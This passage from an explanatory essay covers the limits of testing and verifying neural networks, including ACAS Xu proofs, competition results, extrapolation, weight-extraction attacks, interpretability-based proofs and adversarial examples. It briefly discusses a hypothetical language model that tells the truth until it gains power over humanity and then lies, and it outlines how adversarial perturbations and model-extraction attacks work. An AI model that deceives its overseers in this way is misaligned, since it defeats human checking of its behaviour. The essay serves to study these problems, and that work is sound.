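The advantage is greater when the region is small. The third property covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying fast. The seventh covers every direction, distances up to 60,760 feet and a wide range of speeds, a region about 40 million times larger. A grid of 10^10 tests across the larger region would put only 800 in the smaller one, all at the same distance and relative heading. Reluplex proved the third property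 for all 42 networks but ran out of time on the seventh. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout partly to the size of the seventh property's region.

### Verification in 2026

Current tools are much faster. Many bound the output of each undecided unit between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the network to get a range for the final output. If the range is too wide to settle the property, the tool splits the region or a unit into cases and tries again. Graphics processors can work on many of these cases at once.

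*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part the previous year, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

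The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. This result doesn't justify expecting the same rate on an arbitrary network, because participants voted on which problems to include, and proposers chose networks and regions they thought tools might handle, though some also removed the easiest cases.

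| Networks in the 2026 competition | Weights | Inputs | Region to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of the generator's settings |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

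The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Changing one pixel of an image leaves most units in the same state, so a solver has far fewer cases to consider than if every pixel could change. Training also affects the difficulty. Ladner and colleagues describe running α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, the tool ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 checks, and on 14% for the worst network.

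Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply signals together and convert scores into proportions, so fixing which units are on or off does not make the network linear. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of images correctly on a ten-class task. A modest language model has about a billion weights, more than 10,000 times as many as either vision transformer.

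*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) are recent attempts to extend verification to transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates types of transformer to simpler abstract machines whose abilities and limits theorists already understand. For some small networks, a proof can build on an understanding of the rule the network has learned. None of these methods can yet prove general safety properties of a large language model.

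Verifiers can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their results were therefore not strictly guaranteed. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one incorrect result (or missing counterexample) for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for a tool whose developer blamed a late bug. The organisers can usually identify a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. As a partial remedy, the competition includes some problems with known answers, including hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. A longer-term aim is to make each tool produce a proof that a separate program can check.

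One entrant, SobolBox, relied on sampling. It spreads test inputs evenly through the region, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the output range it has found contains no violation. The organisers counted 559 of its answers as correct and two as incorrect, so sampling with a good search can give the right answer on many of these problems. However, a violation could still lie between the samples, so when SobolBox reports that a property holds, its developer calls the result "high-confidence but unsound". Other methods draw random samples around an input and give a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

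### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof removes all uncertainty about one property in one region. The region can include inputs unlike any the tester has run, so verification can remove uncertainty that would otherwise be inductive. How much a proof can cover depends on the region the tester specifies and the computation available. It establishes nothing outside that region, so a proof about intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away does not establish what the network outputs at 1,400 feet.

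The tester also has to express the property in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, and may get it wrong. In the 2017 study, the solver correctly found that 35 of the 36 networks violated the second property, but the fault was in the property. It had seemed reasonable, yet the researchers later decided that the violations were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

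Checking a single output cannot establish that the aircraft will not collide, because that also depends on how both aircraft move after the advisory. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Some tools, including CORA in the 2026 competition, can analyse a network together with a model of the vehicle it controls. The proof then covers the vehicle's movement, but the result depends on how accurate that model is.

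The inputs may also not match the real situation. If a faulty sensor reports that an intruder 1,600 feet ahead is 40,000 feet away, a proof may guarantee the output "clear of conflict" for those readings. The image generators in the competition raise a similar problem. A proof over their five settings, which stand for a range of road scenes, covers every image that the generators can produce from those settings, but a real camera may produce images that the generators cannot.

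## Small networks whose rule or form is known

Each ACAS Xu proof established one property in one region, but did not explain in general how the networks choose an advisory. Someone who has a general account of how a device works can learn much more from a few tests. Worden (2026) illustrates this in *AI and World Models* with two machines that multiply whole numbers.

The first machine multiplies two numbers by looking up their product in a huge table, and nobody knows where the entries came from. Worden argues that if it gives the right answer in 120 tests, the tester has learned about those 120 entries and nothing about the others. The second machine is an ordinary pocket calculator. Its designers can prove that its procedure gives the right product for any pair of numbers, so the tests only need to check that the machine follows the procedure.

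Knowing how a machine works can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. The multiplication method taught in school builds all their products from 100 products of single digits, plus some adding and carrying. A tester who knows that a machine uses this method can check those parts and rely on the proof that the method works for the rest. If the machine instead looks up each product in a stored table, 100 correct answers leave 99,999,900 entries unchecked.

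One might reply that every correct answer should at least make a perfect table more probable. Worden's response is that the starting probability is unknown, and may be so small that no finite number of tests would bring it close to 1. This depends on what the alternatives are. Suppose the tester gives a perfect table a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise expects each entry to be right or wrong with equal probability. After 20 correct answers the two possibilities are about equally likely, and after 40 the odds favour a perfect table by about a million to one. However, a table with a single wrong entry would pass 120 random tests more than 99.999% of the time, so the tests barely count against it. (Random tests can still limit the overall failure rate without any theory of the machine.)

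Worden thinks large neural networks resemble the table. He holds that a useful theory of a device predicts its outputs and is much simpler than the data it explains. He argues that the only theory available for a network with billions of weights is the list of weights, and that the only way to get a prediction from it is to run the network. A tiny change in the input might change the output completely, so no proof can cover a range of inputs. Further training only makes the theory longer. He therefore recommends relying on a network only inside a separate system that engineers understand and that can block its outputs.

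His claim that such a theory is impossible goes too far. Reluplex proved properties of ACAS Xu networks for whole ranges of inputs, and a slope limit calculated from a network's weights bounds how much a small change in the input can change the output. Such proofs are not yet possible for large language models, but this is a limit of current methods. The number of weights sets only an upper limit on how complicated a network's behaviour is. A list of every transistor in a calculator would be very long, but the calculator would still have a short description. Worden's table would also have a short description if all its entries were right. Researchers have to study a particular network to find out whether it has one.

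### Many rules fit the same results

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, similarly argues that neither tests nor studies of a language model's internal workings can establish which rule it has learned. The model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at the start of 2026 and then to lie. Both rules fit everything the model does before that date. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with any later one.

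The problem is much older than neural networks. David Hume argued in 1739 that inferences from observed to unobserved cases assume that the two resemble each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he thought nobody could justify this assumption. Logic cannot prove it, because nature could change its course without contradiction, and an argument from past experience would already assume it.

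In 1955, Nelson Goodman added that observations do not determine what counts as resemblance. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if observed before a certain time, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. Arvan's second rule has the same structure as "grue".

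This argument applies to calculators as much as to language models. A calculator might multiply correctly only until next Tuesday, and no test before then could rule that out. People trust calculators anyway because they know how they work. The alternatives can also be improbable even if there are infinitely many of them. If one rule has a probability of 0.9, infinitely many others can share the remaining 0.1, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.025 and so on.

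A trained network is also more constrained than nature, because it is a fixed function and its output can depend on the date only if the date affects its input. For a small network, a solver can check every date in a range, so studying the weights can sometimes exclude one of Arvan's rules before its date arrives.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that scientists can rely on a computer to multiply large numbers without checking the result. In his view, a good record on test data does not justify the same trust in a network whose workings nobody understands. Networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use, where situations that are rare in the test data may be more common. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but he believes philosophers have yet to explain why.

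### Straight lines outside the training range

A tester may know a network's general form without knowing the rule it has learned. For example, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output must eventually follow a straight line if the input keeps moving in one direction. This alone doesn't help much, because the last bend could be very far out.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks usually become nearly linear close to the edge of their training data. They first analysed an idealised network with one hidden layer, infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. They proved that a step of size h from the point tv in the direction v changes the output by an amount that approaches βh as t grows, where β is a constant slope for that direction. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks roughly in proportion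 to 1/t.

They then tested ordinary networks with two or four layers that had learned functions such as quadratics, cosines and square roots, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded about 100 outputs along each direction beyond the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. Over 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means the outputs lie exactly on the line. An R² of 0.99 still allows typical deviations of 10% of the outputs' standard deviation.

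This can help with the network that predicts stopping distances. Suppose the true distance in metres is the speed in km/h squared, divided by 200, and the training data stop at 100 km/h. At that speed the distance is 50 metres and the curve's slope is 1 metre per km/h. If the network continues in a straight line with that slope, it will predict 100 metres at 150 km/h, when the true distance is 112.5 metres. That prediction is dangerously short, but a tester could have foreseen it from runs at speeds up to 100 km/h. Unlike in the slope-limit example, more runs near 100 km/h would reduce the uncertainty at 150 km/h, because they would measure the slope more accurately.

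The experiments don't fully justify that calculation. Xu and colleagues measured how straight the outputs were outside the training range, but an output can be straight there and have a different slope from the one inside the range. A few runs just past the edge would check this. In some directions, a straight line also fit the outputs poorly. Training tends to produce straight lines but doesn't guarantee them, because ReLU units can still bend the output further out. Three of these units were enough to make the narrow spike in the verification example, and someone could place that spike at 150 km/h.

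Extrapolating in a straight line gives the right answer only if the true relationship is also straight in that direction, and even then the training data matter. For the idealised network, Xu and colleagues proved that training recovers a linear relationship everywhere, given enough examples, if the data extend in every direction from the origin. In principle, twice as many well-chosen examples as inputs are enough, so a network with 32 inputs could learn the relationship from 64 examples. In experiments with ordinary networks, errors outside the training range were small when the data covered all directions, but much larger when one input was constant or some inputs were always positive.

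Missing combinations can cause the same problem in more realistic data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Adding more desert photographs would not train the network to handle camels elsewhere.

People can also build knowledge of the right form into the network or its inputs. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of three simulated stars that were at least 30 metres apart, then tested them at distances of 1 to 20 metres. Networks that received only the stars' masses, positions and velocities failed at the new distances. The researchers then used their knowledge of physics to add an input, calculated from the masses and positions, that already contained the difficult part of the law of gravity. This input gave the networks no new information, but it made the task more nearly linear, and they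 extrapolated well.

### Fixing a network from its answers

Knowing the form of a function can sometimes turn a few results into complete knowledge. Suppose a tester knows that a function has the form

f(x) = c + a × ReLU(x − b)

but does not know the numbers a, b and c. The function is flat at c until x reaches b, and then rises or falls with slope a. Runs at 0, 6 and 8 return 1, 7 and 13. The slope changes between the two pairs of results, so the bend must be somewhere between 0 and 6. The last two results give a slope of 3, and following that line back to a height of 1 puts the bend at 4. The value at 15 must then be 1 + 3 × 11 = 34, with no uncertainty at all.

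If the bend had been at 12, every run between 0 and 10 would have returned 1. A thousand more runs there would not have revealed the bend or limited the value at 15. The tester needs to know the form and to sample a region where every part of it affects the output.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that the same kind of inference works for complete ReLU networks. They treated the weights as unknowns and solved for them using the network's outputs. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks and an upper bound on the difference between each network and its reconstruction.

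| Weights | Inputs | Runs | Runs per weight | Largest possible difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 10 | 66,000 | 312 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| 1,110 | 40 | 228,000 | 206 | 9 × 10^-8 |
| 4,020 | 80 | 371,000 | 92 | 7 × 10^-13 |
| 25,120 | 784 | 602,000 | 24 | 6 × 10^-9 |
| 100,480 | 784 | 2,970,000 | 30 | 4 × 10^-8 |

The largest network reads images of handwritten digits. About three million runs were enough to reconstruct it, far fewer than the 10^1568 in the earlier grid. The proof of exponential growth allowed any function within a slope limit, whereas here the tester knows the function's form and has to find only about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

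The conditions are demanding. Carlini and colleagues knew the architecture: the number of layers and units and how they connect. They received outputs with full 64-bit precision and could enter any numbers, including inputs that looked nothing like digits. They also searched adaptively. The bounds in the table apply over a region that includes inputs on both sides of the point where each unit switches on. Ordinary test images might all leave some unit off, and the tester would then have the same problem as with the bend at 12.

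The researchers could measure the remaining error because they had the original networks. In most cases they compared the two sets of weights directly, after allowing for changes that don't affect the output, such as reordering the units in a layer, or doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out. A tester with only the outputs could not make this comparison.

The 2020 method's computing time could grow exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removes this exponential growth and applies the improved method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.

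*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reconstructs networks that return only labels, not scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves every label the same, so the reconstruction is correct only up to such a constant. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), the method took exponential time, a problem later researchers overcame. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to units that scale down negative signals instead of replacing them with zero.

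These networks are all tiny compared with a modern language model, and the approach requires them to be piecewise linear. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the only assumption essential to their method. A transformer's attention layers are not piecewise linear.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a network's outputs on part of its input space determine all its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. Knowing every output in that region would then remove all uncertainty about inputs outside it. However, the theorem requires the outputs throughout a solid block of inputs, which no finite set of tests can supply. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) gives conditions under which finitely many tests can rule out other networks with nearly the same weights, but a network with very different weights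 could still fit every result.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that almost every ReLU architecture has some range of weights that the complete function determines. It also describes networks whose weights remain ambiguous even though they have no removable units. This ambiguity doesn't affect testing, because all the possible weights produce the same output for every input. Uncertainty about behaviour remains when networks agree in the sampled region but differ elsewhere.

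Reconstruction is of little direct use to a developer, who already has the weights and still can't foresee every output.

### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have sometimes worked out the rule a small network follows. The best-known case is a transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with positions numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

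The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the correct answers for those pairs but did badly on the rest, much like Worden's table. After much more training, it also gave the right answers for pairs it had not seen, much like his calculator. The early and late versions were almost equally good on the training pairs, so a tester who used only those pairs could not have told them apart.

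Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and internal signals of the late version to find out how it worked. It represents each number as an angle around a circle, using sines and cosines. To add a and b it uses standard identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

where A and B are the two angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would still score about 0.998, so the lead would be very small. The network adds together the scores for several values of k, five in the main example. A wrong answer that does well for one value usually does worse for another, which makes the lead larger.

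The researchers tested this explanation by removing components of the network's internal signals. Performance fell when they removed the components for the five values of k, but not when they removed the others. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. This is strong evidence for the rule, but it does not prove that every answer is correct, because the remaining 5% could change which answer scores highest in some cases. For this network, every answer can be checked directly, since running all 12,769 pairs takes hardly any time.

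Understanding a network's rule becomes more useful when there are too many inputs to run them all. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this understanding to prove minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers whose task was to find the largest number in a short list. If each number can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers and about 10^18 lists of ten.

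The networks solved the task by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can use this by checking from the weights how much more the network attends to larger numbers than to smaller ones, and whether it copies each number correctly. Many lists involve the same few comparisons, so the proof does not have to consider each list separately. The computation needed for one type of proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values. For 64 values the cube is 262,144, although the actual amount of computation is larger because each step takes more work.

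Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than running every input would have shown, but the gap was smaller when the proof relied on a more faithful explanation of the network. A proof's length and the strength of its guarantee therefore give a practical measure of understanding, because an explanation that misses something important will lead to a long proof or a weak guarantee.

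The main obstacle was the part of the weights that looked like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything it leaves unexplained. If ten small effects can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1. If the effects are independent, they usually largely cancel, and the typical total is about 0.3. This difference becomes more serious as networks get larger, which is one reason some researchers have turned to deductive estimates that don't require a worst-case proof.

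### Do networks favour simple rules?

Most networks have no known rule, but a tester might ask what kinds of rule training tends to produce. Many networks are too small to store a separate answer for every possible input. The digit classifier with 100,480 weights stores about 6.4 million bits at 64 bits per weight, while storing an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every 28-by-28 greyscale image would take about 10^1888 bits. The network therefore has to use the same weights for enormous numbers of images, although it could still have a few strange exceptions.

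Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger reply to the comparison with a table in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. If all these functions were equally likely, knowing the output for 64 inputs would reveal nothing about the other 64, as with Worden's table when its entries are unrelated.

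Random weights produced simple functions, which have short descriptions, far more often than complicated ones. This bias was strong enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions, and it helped to predict which functions training would find. When the researchers weakened the bias by changing the scale of the starting weights, the networks could still fit the training data but did worse on other inputs.

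This undermines the assumption that outputs for different inputs are unrelated. A network that answers many varied tests correctly is more likely to have learned something general than to contain 120 entries that happen to be correct. This also answers part of Arvan's argument, because even if infinitely many rules fit the results, they may not be equally likely.

The preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee how a network will behave on a particular input. Two simple rules can agree on all the training data, as "animals of this shape are camels" and "animals in deserts are camels" do in the photo collection, and the network may learn the wrong one. A network can also learn a complicated rule if the examples require it. The evidence from seven-input functions is clear partly because researchers can list every input, which they can't do for a large language model, so it doesn't establish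 how strong the preference is in such a model.

A preference for simple rules is also better at excluding a particular exception than at excluding exceptions in general. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its probability, and a model tells the truth except when its prompt gives one particular date. Choosing one day from the next 359 years takes about 17 bits, so specifying the date makes each such rule about 131,000 times less likely. But there are about 131,000 possible dates, so specifying the date doesn't lower the combined probability of these rules. Only the bits that describe the rest of the exception lower it. If all the dates are equally likely, a tester who tries 1,000 of them and finds no exception has excluded less than 1% of these rules.

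## Image classifiers and errors close to tested images

If a model gives false answers on only one date, a tester can at least tell the inputs that cause the failure apart from the rest. Image classifiers, however, can fail on images that look the same as ones they classify correctly. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often by too little for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research groups discovered the problem independently, one of them while studying how attackers might evade security software.

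*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a typical case. An ordinary network correctly classified 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. An attack program was then allowed to change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For each image the network had classified correctly, the program found a change that caused an error, so the network's accuracy under attack was 0%.

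Programs like this usually use the network's weights to calculate which way to change each colour value to make the correct class less likely. They change the values slightly in that direction, then repeat the process.

Testing more photographs would not reveal these errors. Each image has up to 17^3,072 variants within the 8-step limit, or about 10^3780, and an ordinary test checks only one of them. Trying variants at random doesn't help much either. Suppose a network calculates its score for the correct class by adding some of the 3,072 values and subtracting the rest. Moving every value one step in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3,072. Moving each value one step in a random direction typically changes the score by only about √3,072, or 55, because most of the changes cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but many are close to linear over such short distances, and an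 early explanation of adversarial examples relied on this.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can specify the exact distribution of natural photographs, so it is hard to determine how close a typical photograph is to an error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by introducing a simpler task. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to classify which sphere the point is on.

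A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. This puts its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

The researchers then searched for errors from random starting points on the inner sphere, using the same kind of small steps as an attack on an image. They kept the search on the sphere, so the test distribution could have produced every point it reached. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

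These errors lie inside the sampled region, so the uncertainty about them is structural, and denser testing would reduce it in principle. But placing a test within 0.18 of every point on the inner sphere would take more than 10^370 tests, far more than the grids that were already impractical for ten inputs.

The results depended heavily on the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, a network trained on only 100 points made no errors on the spheres. The search also found no errors in the experiments with 10 to 90 dimensions, although it could have missed some. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error settled at about 0.7.

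### Why rare errors can be close to most points

Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of a sphere, and all the errors are in a round cap at the north pole. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the cap would reach down to a latitude of about 78.5 degrees, and a point on the equator would be 1.27 from the cap's nearest edge in a straight line.

In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Most points are therefore very close to the equator, whichever direction you choose as north. Each coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution, so the top 1% of points begin 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.104. A point on the equator is therefore only about 0.104 from the cap, even though the cap still covers 1% of the sphere.

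A cap is the most favourable arrangement. Gilmer and colleagues use an older theorem in geometry to show that no other set of errors covering the same share of the sphere can be further away on average. If μ is the error rate and n the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in 10 million, this gives 0.23. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 10^25, which is far too low to measure by random testing.

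A second network in the same study shows how a rule can be wrong in many places and still almost always give the right answer. In suitably rotated coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀, this network calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the result is more than 1. It is correct everywhere if every α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A typical point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the result is close to the average of the αs. If that average is 0.8, the answer is correct. But if α₁ is 1.2, a point whose whole length lies along z₁ gives 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere.

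After the network was trained on a million points, well over half of the αs were outside the permitted range. From their values, the researchers estimated an error rate of at most one in 100 billion, and 20 million random tests produced no errors. With unlimited training data, every α was within the range. Anyone who knows the network's form can check the 500 αs to confirm that it makes no errors.

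The argument about spheres doesn't fully apply to photographs. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but was, on average, 6.59 away from an image. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone doesn't force errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats the result for spheres as a warning and says it probably doesn't explain adversarial examples by itself.

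Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks assign far too many images to each class. They started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network gave it more than a 90% probability of belonging to a chosen class, such as cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas natural images of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. The starting noise already varied in every direction, so the larger number probably shows mainly that almost any noise image is close to one the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. Among 18 networks, those whose class images varied in fewer directions tended to withstand attacks better. This correlation supports the proposal but doesn't show which property causes the other.

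### What counts as outside the sample

These results make it harder to say where a sampled region ends. The usual boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is the convex hull of the data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new data with more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside this hull, even when they come from the same source as the old data.

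A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than all the data in at least one direction. One input variable gives only two directions, but hundreds of variables give so many that a new point will nearly always be the furthest out in one of them. For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, new points usually fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points, which is about 10^13 for 100 dimensions and 10^115 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions.

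Balestriero and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They cut small patches from the centres of images and checked how many test patches were inside the hull of the training patches. The share fell towards zero as the patches grew, well before they reached full size. The researchers then repeated the check on a network's internal representation of each image, which consists of 512 numbers. When they used only 30 of these numbers, the hull contained 14% of the digit images, 1% of the images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and none from CIFAR-10. Networks still classify many images outside the hull correctly, so the researchers conclude that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will succeed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition to point out that such data require extrapolation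 even when their source does not change.

Critics reply that the hull is the wrong boundary. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, according to which natural data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Describing the position of a mobile phone takes three coordinates, for example, but nearly all phones are close to the curved surface of the Earth. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that much of what the hull definition treats as extrapolation is interpolation along such a surface.

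For example, suppose a tester has sampled 12 evenly spaced points on a circle. Their convex hull is a 12-sided polygon, so a new point on the circle midway between two neighbours is just outside it. The centre of the circle is well inside the hull, but it is far from every sample and may be unlike anything in the data.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this objection and showed that even if the data follow a one-dimensional curve, new points rarely fall inside the hull when the curve winds through many dimensions. This is a good answer to anyone who expects most new data to fall inside the hull because of the manifold hypothesis, but it doesn't show that being inside the hull matters.

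In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) also disputes part of the experimental finding. He found that most test samples were inside the hull of the training samples in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and that measures of closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

Closeness to tested data therefore seems a better guide than the hull for natural images, but it doesn't guarantee correct classification, since adversarial examples are extremely close to tested images. The errors on the spheres were exactly on the surface where the data lie, which contradicts some researchers' view that adversarial examples are always slightly off that surface. For photographs, uncertainty about slightly altered images is structural if the tester defines the region to include every small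 alteration of each photograph, but inductive if the region includes only natural photographs, even when the alteration is invisible.

### Points off the line

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) describes a kind of prediction that is neither interpolation nor extrapolation. Suppose a function has two inputs, x and y, but all the data have y = 20 and therefore lie on a single line. Ord calls predicting a value off that line hyperpolation. More generally, hyperpolation means predicting values outside the smallest flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all the data.

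In his main example, the values along the line follow

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

One way to extend this function to other values of y is to ignore y and use the same formula everywhere. Another is to notice that 400 is 20² and replace it with y², which gives

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²))

This describes circular ripples centred on x = 0, y = 0. The two extensions agree at every point on the line y = 20, so no number of tests there can distinguish between them, but at the centre of the ripples the first gives about 0.41 and the second gives 1.

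Ord prefers the ripples because they are a simpler pattern that explains where the 400 came from. This is a sensible way to guess at a law of nature, and such guesses often succeed. When a wall lamp casts a curved patch of light, for instance, we can work out the invisible cone of light that produced it. But Ord accepts that infinitely many extensions are possible and that none is correct as a matter of logic.

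It is also unclear how well the approach works for a trained network, which may not have learned a simple pattern. Suppose the corner pixels are black in every training image and the network receives black as 0. The weights that multiply those pixels then have no effect on the training error, so standard training may leave them at their random starting values. Tests on images with black corners would not reveal the effect of those weights, but a single white corner might change the network's answer.

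### Certifying a region with noisy copies

Sampling can sometimes establish a result for every input in a region. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this by building a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

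Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and the original classifier labels a share p of all possible noisy copies of an image as A, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier therefore labels the image A. Altering the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, doesn't change this label as long as the original classifier still labels more than half of the altered image's noisy copies as A.

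Since only p is known about the original classifier, the proof must cover the worst case for where it answers B. The alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The further a point lies in that direction, the higher its new probability is relative to its old one. The worst possible classifier therefore answers A up to a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and B beyond it.

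Only the noise along the direction of the shift now matters, and it has standard deviation σ. For the share of A answers to be p, the boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original image. After the shift it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead, so the share of A answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and converts a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This share is more than half if r is less than

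R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

which is the certified radius. If p is 0.99, for example, R is 2.33σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

The result assumes nothing about the original classifier and doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels. It doesn't require an exponential number of tests because averaging over the noise makes the new classifier smooth. Two similar images have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their shares of A answers must also be similar. The noise therefore creates the kind of slope limit that the tester had to assume in the earlier one-variable example.

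The tester has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Suppose n copies all get the answer A. If the true share were below 0.001^(1/n), the chance of n identical answers would be less than 0.1%. The tester can therefore use 0.001^(1/n) in place of p, with at most a 0.1% risk of claiming a radius that is too large.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lowest plausible value of p | Certified radius |
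|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99999931 | 4.83σ |

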